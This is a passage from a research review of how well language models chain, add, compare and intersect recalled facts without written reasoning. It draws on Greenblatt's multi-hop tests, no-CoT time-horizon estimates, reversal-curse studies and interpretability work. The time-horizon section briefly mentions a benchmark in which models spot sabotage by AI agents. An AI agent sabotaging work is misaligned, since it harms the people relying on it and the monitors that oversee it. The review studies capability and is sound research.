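| 3 | The flower of the state whose place in joining the Union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death | Pushkin → 37 → Nebraska → goldenrod |
| 4 | The state whose place in joining the Union equals the day of the month on which a best actress winner was born, where Che Guevara's age at death gives the number of the Academy Awards ceremony | Guevara → 39 → Elizabeth Taylor → 27 → Florida |

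Greenblatt never used the same type of template twice in a chain, because a question that goes from an element to its atomic number and back would be trivial. The questions are designed so that blind guessing succeeds less than 5% of the time, and the very low two-hop score of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, suggests that guessing rarely works in practice.

Greenblatt also checked that the questions were answerable. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the composed questions when it could reason in writing first. He reports these checks only for Opus 4.5, and the scores below are plain accuracies, so an older model such as GPT-4 may have missed some questions because it didn't know the facts.

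In the main test, a reply had to begin with the answer. A model that wrote "The winner was" before the right name got no credit.

### Accuracy by model and number of hops

Greenblatt tried three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question followed by the numbers 1 to 300 as filler tokens, and the question written five times.

| Model | Prompt | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Question alone | 46% | 18% |
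| Gemini 3 Pro | With filler tokens | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Question alone | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | With filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | Best of the three prompts | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Of these three models, only Gemini 3 Pro clearly can chain three facts. Guessing alone could reach almost 5%, so GPT-4's three-hop score is no evidence that it can, and the evidence for Opus 4 is weak.

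Gemini's scores are also the hardest to trust, because users can't switch off its written reasoning. Greenblatt got around this by prefilling (writing the start of the model's reply for it) and by showing it 20 worked examples with immediate answers. He counted a reply as wrong if it came back with any reasoning. This unusual set-up may have lowered Gemini's scores. But the scores would be too high if Gemini sometimes reasoned in writing and OpenRouter, the service that relayed its replies, left the reasoning out. Greenblatt put the chance of a large overestimate from such a fault at a little under 10%. He had capped replies at 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the cap made no substantial difference. Gemini also stayed near chance on four-hop questions, which written reasoning should have made easy.

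The results depend on which facts the questions use. Greenblatt also tried a smaller set of two-hop questions about facts he expected models to recall more readily, with only elements and the order of the states as the final step. Opus 4 rose from 31% on the full set to 52% on the smaller one, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, which cut Gemini's lead from 29 points to 1. He tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, whom the smaller set leaves out. The size of Gemini's lead therefore reflects the choice of templates as much as the models' ability to combine facts.

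### Does each added hop cost the same?

Suppose that the first lookup always succeeds, which is roughly what the 99.7% on single facts suggests for Opus 4.5. Suppose also that each further hop succeeds with the same probability *s*, regardless of what came before. Then

accuracy on *n* hops = *s*^(*n* − 1)

Two-hop accuracy is then *s*, three-hop accuracy should be *s*², and four-hop accuracy should be *s*³. For Gemini 3 Pro with filler tokens, *s* is 0.60, which predicts 36% on three hops and 22% on four.

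| Model and prompt | Two hops, measured | Three hops, predicted | Three hops, measured | Four hops, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 36% | 34% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, question alone | 46% | 21% | 18% | 10% |
| Opus 4, filler | 31% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Opus 4, question alone | 17% | 3% | 5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 9.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 0.1% |

The three-hop predictions are within about three percentage points of the measurements, and lucky guesses can explain why the two weakest results are above their predictions. The fit is worse if we assume the first lookup fails as often as the others. Each hop would then succeed with probability √0.60, or 77%, and Gemini with filler tokens should get 46% on three hops instead of 34%.

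The calculation predicts 22% accuracy for Gemini on four-hop questions, but Gemini scored at or near chance, which is below 5%. If its accuracy was at most 5%, the fourth hop succeeded in at most about 15% of the cases where the first three did (5 divided by 34), compared with 57% for the third hop (34 divided by 60).

A limit on serial depth would produce a drop like this if the model has enough layers for three lookups in sequence but not four. Greenblatt found that models do better when they recall several numbers and add them, where no lookup depends on the result of another. This also suggests that the dependence is part of the difficulty.

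But the four-hop questions also use harder facts. All of Greenblatt's published four-hop examples need either an award winner's day of birth or the number of counties in a state partway through the chain, and a model probably recalls those less reliably than Pushkin's age. Many chains also need the model to add 1900 to a number, an extra computation that isn't counted as a hop. A test would have to use the same relations at every chain length to separate the effect of more hops from the effect of harder facts.

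The good fit on three hops doesn't prove that the hops are independent either. If half of all chains had *s* = 0.9 and the other half *s* = 0.3, two-hop accuracy would average 60%, but three-hop accuracy would be 45% (the average of 0.81 and 0.09). Mixing easy and hard chains therefore raises the prediction. Harder facts in the longer chains lower the measured score, so the two effects may partly cancel out here. Detkov and colleagues have since tested stored-fact chains of up to six hops.

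### Why extra tokens help without extra layers

Filler tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34% and Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions from 17% to 31%. Repeating the question worked about as well, and two-hop accuracy rose smoothly with the number of filler tokens or repeats. In earlier tests on competition mathematics, Greenblatt found that the content of the filler hardly mattered. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems with no filler, 51% after a count to 300, 50% after rows of dots and 51% after 300 words of "lorem ipsum" dummy text.

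Tamera Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that replacing written reasoning with dots did not help the commercial models of the time. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to improve in Greenblatt's mathematics tests.

It isn't obvious why filler helps with a chain, since the second lookup still has to wait for the first and extra tokens add no layers. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for an explanation inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one of their tasks, a two-hop question, the model must give the last letter of a name, such as that of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on this task from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%.

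In DeepSeek, the filler passes information from the question to the position that produces the answer. Without filler, that position directs about 16% of its attention at layer 40 to the question. With filler, only 3–4% goes to the question, and 13–18% goes to the filler positions, which have already attended to the question. To test whether the model uses the information at these positions, Brauer and colleagues ran pairs of problems such as "Mozart's age at death plus 93", which added the same number to different facts. They copied the internal state of 100 filler dots from the first problem into the second. The first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

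They also compared how DeepSeek solves a short chain of equations with and without filler. Without filler, the intermediate values appear one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appear in the same layer order but are spread over the dots. (When the model writes its reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it down.) The filler therefore seems to give the model more room for the steps it already does in one forward pass, rather than more steps. A network that has to hold Pushkin, 37, Nebraska and the request for a flower at one or two positions may lose or confuse some of them, but it can keep them apart if it has more positions.

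This account also explains why filler before the question did not help on these tasks, since those tokens can't hold information about a question that comes after them.

Repeating the question may also help because words in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy. In a question that begins "What is the state flower of", the model first processes the words "state flower" before it has read anything about Pushkin. A reader of the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggested two other explanations. Repeats might make the task more prominent to the model, or they might let it try the chain several times in parallel and settle on the most common answer. Parallel attempts would help even if most failed, provided that the wrong answers differed and the right ones agreed. They would not need extra depth, because they would all run through the same layers at the same time.

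Some evidence suggests that prominence does not explain the effect of filler. When Greenblatt changed how the prompt described the filler, Opus 4.5's mathematics score hardly changed, so the tokens themselves seem to matter more than any hint they give about the task. Nobody seems to have tested the idea of parallel attempts on multi-hop questions.

The same reader suggested that models can do simple serial reasoning across tokens, because each position stores values that later positions can use. But if the model computes 37 only at layer 30, the lower layers at later positions can't use it unless the model writes it down.

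### Larger models and newer models

Two-hop accuracy rose from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro in less than three years. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from model size. The two models come from different companies, neither of which has published its model's size, and they also differ in training data, training methods and probably architecture.

Comparisons within one model family, such as Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests of Llama 3, isolate the effect of size better than comparisons across families, and they show smaller gains. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues found in 2024 that evidence for the first hop inside the network became clearly stronger with size, but evidence for the second did not. Karmim and colleagues cite evidence that larger models can even become worse at combining facts because they rely more on memorised shortcuts.

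Kimi K2 and the newer Kimi K2.5 both have about a trillion parameters, so comparing them helps separate the effect of a newer generation from the effect of size. When Brauer and colleagues had them add two recalled numbers without filler or written reasoning, K2 was right 27% of the time and K2.5 39%. That is a sizeable gain, but adding two numbers is easier than following a chain, and this is a single pair of models.

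Opus 4 did better on Greenblatt's chains than its successor, Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 is stronger on most other tasks. Opus 4.5 is also cheaper to use, so it may be a smaller network with fewer layers or less room for facts, but Anthropic has not published the size of either model. Running Greenblatt's questions on several sizes of one open model family, all trained on the same data, would better show the effect of scale.

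### How much work fits before the first word

Greenblatt also worked on a broader study of how much models can do without written reasoning, published on Redwood's blog in 2026. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, puzzles and spotting sabotage.

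They express the result as a time horizon. For each question, they estimate how long a person would need with pencil, paper and a calculator. They then fit a curve that relates a model's success rate to the logarithm of this time. The horizon is the time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. A horizon of three minutes means that the model correctly answers about half of the questions that would take a person three minutes. It does not measure how long the model takes.

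GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning is about three minutes. Ward and colleagues estimate that this horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. At that rate it would grow about 15-fold in four years, but the interval allows for growth between about 4-fold and 430-fold. Measuring questions by the fewest tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needs to solve them with written reasoning gives a doubling time of 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days. The evaluator METR finds that when models may reason in writing, their horizon on software tasks has doubled about every 182 days. The trends with and without written reasoning were similar until GPT-4 and have since diverged, which Ward and colleagues attribute to gains that came mostly from written reasoning.

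A time horizon doesn't translate into a number of hops. Someone who already knew Guevara's age, the actress, her birthday and the order of the states could work out that the answer is Florida in well under three minutes, yet every model in Greenblatt's test was near chance on such questions. Chains seem unusually hard for a model that can't write out its reasoning, probably because many other three-minute tasks contain steps that a network can do in parallel.

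The main dispute about the study concerns long tasks. When the researchers discussed it online, a critic pointed out that only one task in the main analysis takes a person more than half an hour. That task requires the model to spot sabotage by AI agents, and its score is the share of cases it catches at a false alarm rate of about 1%. Small changes in the model can make such a score jump. Another reader noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks of under a minute and of about an hour but poorly on five-minute tasks, whereas a smoothly falling curve would predict the worst performance on the longest tasks. Because there is so little evidence on long tasks, the interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from 50 seconds to about an hour.

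The researchers replied that leaving out any one benchmark made little difference to the trend. Adding longer tasks, mostly ones in which the model writes code or uses software tools over many turns, shortened the doubling time only slightly. The critic objected that a model can write its reasoning in code comments, so these tasks may not measure unwritten reasoning at all.

Many of the human times are also estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, not measurements. Using only tasks with measured times gives almost the same doubling time, 349 days, but widens the interval to 166–1,883 days. The data therefore support steady growth more firmly than any particular rate, and they are a weak basis for Ward and colleagues' extrapolation to about 25 minutes by 2030.

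## Comparing, intersecting and adding recalled facts

The lookups in a comparison, an intersection or a sum can run in parallel, unlike the hops of a chain. Each arrow in the table represents a lookup.

| Shape | What depends on what | Lookups in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Tesla → 86 → radon | 2 |
| Comparison | Einstein → 1879 and Lincoln → 1809; pick the earlier | 1 |
| Sum | uranium → 92 and Tesla → 86; add them | 1 |
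| Intersection | *Inception* → cast and *Interstellar* → cast; find the shared name | 1 |
| Sum, then lookup | Pushkin → 37 and cube → 6 faces; add them; 43 → technetium | 2 |

A model can look up all the numbers in a sum at the same time, but each lookup in a chain needs the result of the one before it. Combining the recalled facts also takes layers, though the number of rounds grows slowly as facts are added. A network could add eight numbers in three rounds by adding four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. If serial depth is what limits a model, sums and comparisons should be easier than chains, and a sum whose result is needed for another lookup should be about as hard as a chain.

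### Gao's prediction and sums of recalled numbers

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. He turned this into two questions on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events. The easier one, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, was whether a model could, by 2026, add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. The harder one was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

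Early attempts showed that a single question proves little. One user reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistently off by one. Another got the right answer from Google's Gemini, which also answered correctly for gold and Einstein but failed badly on another pair that was no harder. Gao wanted a model to be nearly as reliable on the combination as on its parts. If it got 99% of such facts and 99% of such additions right, he would accept 96% on the combined questions, but not 70%.

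Greenblatt tried both questions on newer models. On the easier question, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the right sum in all 128 attempts. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did too when they saw ten worked examples or five copies of the question. On the harder question, Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

He then generated many similar questions, using ages at death, atomic numbers and trivia such as the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the two-number sums right with worked examples and five copies of the question, and 64.7% without examples or repeats. Gemini got 89.0% with filler. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, Opus 4.5's score fell to 7.3% and Gemini's to 36.0%.

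| Model | Sum of two recalled numbers | Element or state given by one recalled number | Element given by a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 85% | 52% | 0% on Gao's question |
| Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | not reported | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 53% | 36.0% |

Greenblatt concludes that Gao's prediction was wrong, and he is right about the two questions as Gao posed them. The case is less clear by Gao's stricter standard, since 85.7% is well short of 96%. However, some of Greenblatt's facts are more obscure than those about uranium and Euler, and would lower any model's score. Gao's rules also excluded worked examples of this kind, which Greenblatt always gave Gemini, but Opus 4.5 answered the uranium question correctly without them.

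The drop in accuracy from sums to elements is roughly what a limit on serial depth would produce. If Gemini gets the sum right about 89% of the time, it then finds the element in only about 40% of those cases (36.0 divided by 89.0). For Opus 4.5, the figure is under 9%. The two sets of questions differ slightly, because the element questions don't include atomic numbers among the facts to be added, but Greenblatt found the types of fact similarly difficult.

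Approximate sums may also contribute. When Gemini added six recalled numbers, about 75% of its answers were within 10 of the right one, and typical totals were close to 300. Its answers tended to be too low, and Greenblatt suspects that it sometimes skips a number. When the question asks for an element rather than a number, even a sum that is off by one leads to the wrong answer.

Accuracy falls as the sums get longer. Greenblatt expected models to get about half of the five-number sums right, but they got fewer. If recall errors were independent and the addition were always correct, Gemini's 89% accuracy on two numbers would imply 94% per number and 75% on five. Recalling more facts at once therefore seems to reduce accuracy by more than separate recall errors would predict, even when no fact depends on another.

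Addition alone is unlikely to be the obstacle. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on a 500-question arithmetic benchmark without written reasoning. Gao had noticed earlier that models add three-digit numbers well when the numbers are in the prompt, and have trouble only when they must also recall them. The form of the question does not guarantee success either, since Kimi K2.5 scored 39% on two-number sums.

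### Comparing stored attributes

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a language model could compare facts about invented people. They wrote biographies of 100,000 people, with details such as birth date, university and major, and trained a small GPT-2-style network on five versions of each biography. The network could then recall nearly every birth date and 98% of the majors. Next they trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Some questions relied on an invented ranking of the 100 majors, which the network had to infer from the training answers.

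| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the month or major first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was one person born in a later month than another? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Does one person's major rank above another's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How many places apart are the two majors? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

These results follow training on questions about 50,000 people. With 10,000 people, the network scored 75.9% on the even-month question and 65.4% on the later-month question when it answered immediately. Training on examples with the month or major written out helped little when the network later had to answer without writing. Larger networks compared majors barely better than chance, even after 2.5 million training examples.

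On this evidence, comparison is at least as hard as a chain. "Was Anya born in an even month?" is a short chain, from Anya to October to "even". After correcting for guessing, the network succeeded on 91% of these questions but only 69% of the comparisons of months. Comparing majors also requires a chain for each person, from the person to a major and from the major to its rank, before the network can compare the two ranks. Birth years need no such conversion because they are already numbers.

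Even a single fact can hide a sequence. Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's networks could give a full birth date, such as "October 2, 1996", but not the year alone. They had learned to produce the year after the month and day, and could not skip to it. (This does not explain the failures with months, which come first in the American date format.)

GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It gave celebrities' birth dates correctly 99% of the time, but when asked who was born first, it was right in 71.1% of cases for people born between 1900 and 1950 and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Writing the dates first fixed such errors. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the difference between the two periods reflects how many relevant examples GPT-4 saw in training. It could also arise if GPT-4 used rough information about each person's era. If births are spread evenly, two people from the longer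 period are about 17 years apart on average, and two from the shorter one about three. Over the longer period, knowing that one person was a silent-film star and the other a rock musician is often enough to tell who was born first without either date.

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that these weaknesses may be inherent to language models and hard to overcome by scaling up. Greenblatt's addition results are evidence against this for larger models. Adding two recalled numbers takes at least as much manipulation as judging whether one number is even, and a model is far less likely to get the sum right by guessing.

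Later work on comparison shows that accuracy depends heavily on the number of items. In *Composition Collapse*, Qwen3-8B got every pair of events right but 13 of 14 rankings of four events wrong. The pairs were easy, with more than 50 years between the events. A random guess would also be right half the time for a pair, but only one time in 24 for a ranking of four. A ranking also requires every comparison to be right. If a model judged each of the six pairs correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would get only 53% of rankings right.

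These failures are not purely failures of latent composition, because the model could write a few sentences before answering. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length, its error rate on rankings of all sizes fell to 4%, but it still missed 53% of questions about which events came after a given one. Badly posed questions may explain some of these errors. One published example asks which of four events happened after the signing of the Magna Carta in 1215, but both the Black Death and the invention of the printing press did.

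Training can improve such comparisons, but mostly on questions with as many events as those in the training set. The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by rewarding right answers to questions about two, four and six events. Its failure rate fell from 70% to under 9% on four-event questions, but only from 81% to 72% on eight-event questions. When they added eight-event questions to the training, the failure rate on those questions fell to 36%.

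### Finding an entity from its attributes

To answer "Which author won the Booker Prize and was born in Mumbai?", a model could recall the prize's winners and the people born in Mumbai in parallel, like the numbers in a sum, and then find the name on both lists (Salman Rushdie). But most texts about Rushdie give his name before his birthplace, and a model that has learned a fact in one direction may be unable to recall it in the other.

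Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*, which reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team tested this by having GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions, then pairing them at random to produce sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". After training on sentences in this order, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word.

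This is less surprising given how models learn. Next-token training rewards a network for predicting the film after "Daphne Barrington", but never for predicting her name from the film, because her name comes first in every training sentence. Geva and colleagues' account of recall also fits this, since it has no step that adds all of an attribute's subjects to the model's representation of that attribute.

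*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that the training objective affects how well a model handles reversed tasks. On one such task, GLM, which learns by filling in blanks in a text, scored about 80%, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored 0%. A modified training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

More text does not solve the problem by itself. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that a few things appear often in text and most appear rarely, so many facts appear in only one order, even in trillions of tokens. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions for the same amount of computing.

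Allen-Zhu and Li tested intersection directly with invented biographies. They asked a network for a person's name given a birth date and city, or a university, major and employer, or all the attributes. Accuracy on new people was close to zero in every case, even when the network had all the attributes and only had to give a first name. Extra clues do not help if the network cannot get from any of them to the person. Accuracy improved only when the training biographies put some attributes before the name.

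A model can sometimes avoid having to recall a fact in reverse. Lists of Booker winners put the prize first, so it could recall the winners and then check where each was born. This turns the question into a chain with dozens of branches, and the model has to recall the winners before it can look up their birthplaces. Writing out the steps makes this kind of approach easier. GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8%. However, it found the verse before a given Bible verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the text for the new number.

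Offering a choice of names also changes the task. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which identifies recall as the bottleneck in factual accuracy, uses both open and four-option questions because recognising a fact differs from producing it. When a question lists four authors, a model can start from each name and try to recall a prize and a birthplace, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

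The question about *Inception* and *Interstellar* avoids the reversal problem, since texts often name a film and then list its cast. A network might answer it by adding up how strongly each actor is associated with each film, but the actor with the highest total may not be in both. For example, Leonardo DiCaprio's strong association with *Inception* alone could outweigh Michael Caine's weaker associations with both films. The method could also arrive at Caine by guessing, because he appears in many of Christopher Nolan's films.

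### Parallel structure or easy guessing?

Sums of two recalled numbers are easier for models than chains. Guessing doesn't explain the difference, since a sum can take hundreds of values and there are only 118 elements. In the closest comparison, Opus 4 got 85% of the sums right and 52% of the two-hop chains that start from similar facts. Part of this gap may arise because a chain needs a second stored fact where the sum needs only addition. But that difference matters less when models add several recalled numbers, and they still do better on those sums than on chains with the same number of hops. The more likely explanation is therefore that models can recall the numbers in a sum in parallel.

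Guessing explains much more of the accuracy on comparisons. Correcting for a 50% chance level reduces GPT-4's 71.1% on birth dates to 42%, and its 52.3% to about 5%. Some of the remainder may come from rough information about when each person lived.

Intersections that start from attributes were the hardest of these question types in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, even though their lookups seem able to run in parallel. Those tests used small networks and GPT-4. Newer models may do better with famous people, whose facts appear in text in both directions. For a little-known author, a model may recall both the prize and the birthplace when given the name, but still fail to produce the name from them.

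## Facts given in the prompt compared with facts stored in the weights

Most of the tests so far required models to recall the facts they had to combine. A prompt can state the facts instead, so the model only has to combine them. In October 2026, Detkov and colleagues compared the two approaches with ImplicitHop, which draws the facts of a chain from the model's memory, the prompt or both.

### The same kind of chain from three sources

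Detkov and colleagues built their chains from 30 Wikidata relations that have a single value, such as a film's director or a person's father. They used popular entities and kept 200 chains of each length from one to six hops. With written reasoning switched off, they posed the questions in three ways:

- From memory, with no supporting facts in the prompt, and only on chains whose single facts the model all knew.
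- From the prompt, which stated the facts but gave every entity an invented name, so that stored facts were no help. The prompt also held 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the model could not simply pick out the only birth year.
- From both, with the facts in the prompt under their real names, among 16 real decoy chains.

The scores below are for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron.

| Hops | From memory | From the prompt |
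|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | not reported | 94% or more |
| 4 | 12% or less | 81% for Kimi |
| 5 | 12% or less | 58% for Kimi, chance for DeepSeek |
| 6 | 2–6% | 29% for Kimi, chance for the other two |

With 17 chains in the prompt, picking one of the final entities at random would be right about 6% of the time.

Facts in the prompt are clearly easier to combine, but accuracy still falls as chains get longer, and by a larger proportion with each hop. Kimi's four-hop score is 82% of its three-hop score, its five-hop score is 72% of its four-hop score, and its six-hop score is half its five-hop score. Accuracy from memory also falls faster than a constant success rate per hop would predict. At a constant rate, a model that composes 64% of two-hop chains would compose 26% of four-hop chains (0.64³), but no model composed more than 12%. A limit on serial depth would explain both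 declines. For facts in the prompt, crowding may also contribute, because 17 two-hop chains contain 34 facts and 17 six-hop chains contain 102.

With both the prompt and memory to draw on, the models answered 36% to 71% of the six-hop questions. This is more than they would get from two independent attempts, one from each source. For example, if Kimi had a 29% chance of success from the prompt and an independent 6% chance from memory, it would succeed 33% of the time. The models may switch between sources within a chain, taking one fact from the prompt and recalling the next. Real names also make guessing easier, since the answer to a chain that begins with an Italian film is more likely than most decoys to be an Italian name. Detkov and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

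*SynthWorlds* (2025) also reports that models did better with real names. It uses two collections of documents with identical links between entities, one with real names and one with invented names. Giving models access to the documents reduced the advantage of real names but did not remove it.

### Lookup tables for Opus 4.5

Greenblatt tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.5 and his own questions. For each hop, he added a table of all possible values to the prompt. The table for the physics Nobel Prize, for instance, listed each year with its winner. Opus 4.5 then only had to look up an entry in one table and find that entry in the next.

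When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Repetition probably helps because the model has already read the question when it processes each row in the second copy. Because the tables used real names, Opus 4.5 could also have used stored facts, but it scored much lower from memory, so those facts probably explain little of its success.

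### Random graphs

The models that composed every two-hop chain in the prompt did badly on another of Detkov and colleagues' tests. This test uses a random network of 50 to 60 points, given as a list of links such as "AB-CD". Each point has about three links on average, and the questions are about the points exactly one, two or three links from a starting point.

| Task | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
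|---|---|---|---|
| Name one such point | 99–100% | 9–40% | 12–24% |
| List all such points | 71–100% | 12% or less | 12% or less |
| Count them | 43–69% | 16% or less | 16% or less |
| Check whether a given point is one | 93–100% | not reported | 49–56% |

Some of these scores are no better than guessing. In a network of this size and density, a typical point has about 8 others exactly two links away and 14 exactly three links away. A random guess would therefore be right roughly 14% of the time for two hops and 25% for three. Twelve other models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

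The most likely reason for the difference is that the network branches. In a Wikidata chain, each fact leads to a single entity, so the model has one name to look for next. A point in the network has several neighbours, and attention may retrieve a blend of their labels that matches none of them well. The model must also avoid returning to the starting point, and no relation such as "director" identifies which link to follow first. Repeating the test with only one outgoing link per point would show how much the branching matters.

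### Why facts in the prompt are easier to use

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, worked out how a small three-layer transformer combines two facts in a prompt. Each prompt contained five chains of arbitrary symbols, with one fact linking A to B and a later fact linking B to C. The prompt ended with the first symbol of one chain, and the network had to produce that chain's last symbol. The symbols changed roles from prompt to prompt, so the network could not memorise any links.

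The trained network uses one layer for each of three steps:

1. Within each fact, the second symbol picks up a copy of the first. The position of B now also records A, and the position of C also records B.
2. The final position, which holds A, attends to the position that records A and copies B from it.
3. The final position now holds B as well. It attends to the position that records B and copies C.

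Accuracy hardly changed when Guo and colleagues skipped the MLPs, so almost all of the computation happens in attention. Each additional hop would need one more layer.

The network learned this suddenly. For about the first 400 training steps, it guessed among the five possible endings. It could recognise them because a bridge appears in two facts and an ending in only one. After about 800 training steps, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Guo and colleagues built a simplified model with just three adjustable numbers, one for each step of the computation. It showed the same jump without the guessing phase, which supports their view that the jump happens when the three steps start to work together.

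A large model has dozens of layers that could do this kind of matching. If it finds the bridge entity at layer 20, attention at layer 21 can still look up that name in the prompt. A stored fact is harder to reach, because the model must find the bridge entity before the last layers that can retrieve the second fact. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), ordinary networks were trained on invented facts, and those facts became readable mostly near the last layers, leaving few layers for another lookup. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found earlier hops in shallower layers and later hops in deeper ones, although *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes that models always follow this order.

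The small transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained could use a stored fact as the second hop only if it had already done so in training. A model can match a name in the prompt without having trained on that particular fact, because the same operation works for any name. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports that models can also combine invented facts that appear together in one training document.

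*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can store a fact without having it available at the position where the second lookup would use it. The researchers applied the logit lens, a method that translates a network's internal state into likely next words, to 1,302 Wikidata facts that Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly. When the model was asked for a single fact, the right word was among the top ten at the answer position for 78% of the facts. When the same word was the bridge in a composed question, it was among the top ten at the bridge's position in at most 0.1% of cases, in any layer from 8 to 26.

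They then retrained the model on first-hop facts it had already stored, using a method that made the bridge readable at that position. Accuracy on chains whose two facts were both stored rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text gave 57%. Since the training added no new information, the improvement must come from how the model represents the facts. But before retraining, the model already answered 75% of these chains correctly even though the bridge was almost never readable, so it must often represent the bridge in a form that the logit lens misses, or answer without it.

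### Smaller models that fail with the facts in front of them

Stating the facts in the prompt does not always help. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu tested 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Some were transformers, and others used designs that compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. The test was what he considers close to the simplest possible two-hop question. A prompt of about 100 tokens gives three people's birth years, pairs each person with someone new who was born in the same year, and asks when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

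Nearly all the models scored within five percentage points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%. After correcting for guessing, this means they combined the facts in about a quarter of cases. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. The models trained on 1 trillion tokens could find a single fact, scoring at least 99.1% when the prompt gave five people's birth years and asked for one of them.

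Guo and colleagues found a similar failure in Llama 2 7B. The model could identify A's grandchild from a chain such as "A is the father of B, B is the father of C" when the prompt contained nothing else. Adding one unrelated chain of the same kind halved the probability of the right answer, because the model divided probability almost evenly between the last names in the two chains.

| Test | Model | Other chains in the prompt | Two-hop result |
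|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitHop | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | 16 | 100% |
| Greenblatt's tables, repeated | Opus 4.5 | every row of the tables | 100% |
| Part 4.2 | 8-billion-parameter transformers, pretraining only | 2 | about 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, pretraining only | 1 | close to guessing |

The models at the top of the table are probably much larger. Size seems to help, since only Allen-Zhu's largest transformers beat chance, but small models can learn the task. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant and one unrelated chain. Afterward, the model gave the right answer with high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025) describes a test in which models follow links listed in the prompt for up to 16 hops. Transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters reached near-perfect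 accuracy on it when trained on such questions from the start.

Training on more ordinary text does not seem to be enough at this size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models, yet with one unrelated chain in the prompt, the version without later training did about as badly as Llama 2 7B. It favoured the right answer somewhat more when there were several unrelated chains. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is closer to the sudden jump they saw in their small network.

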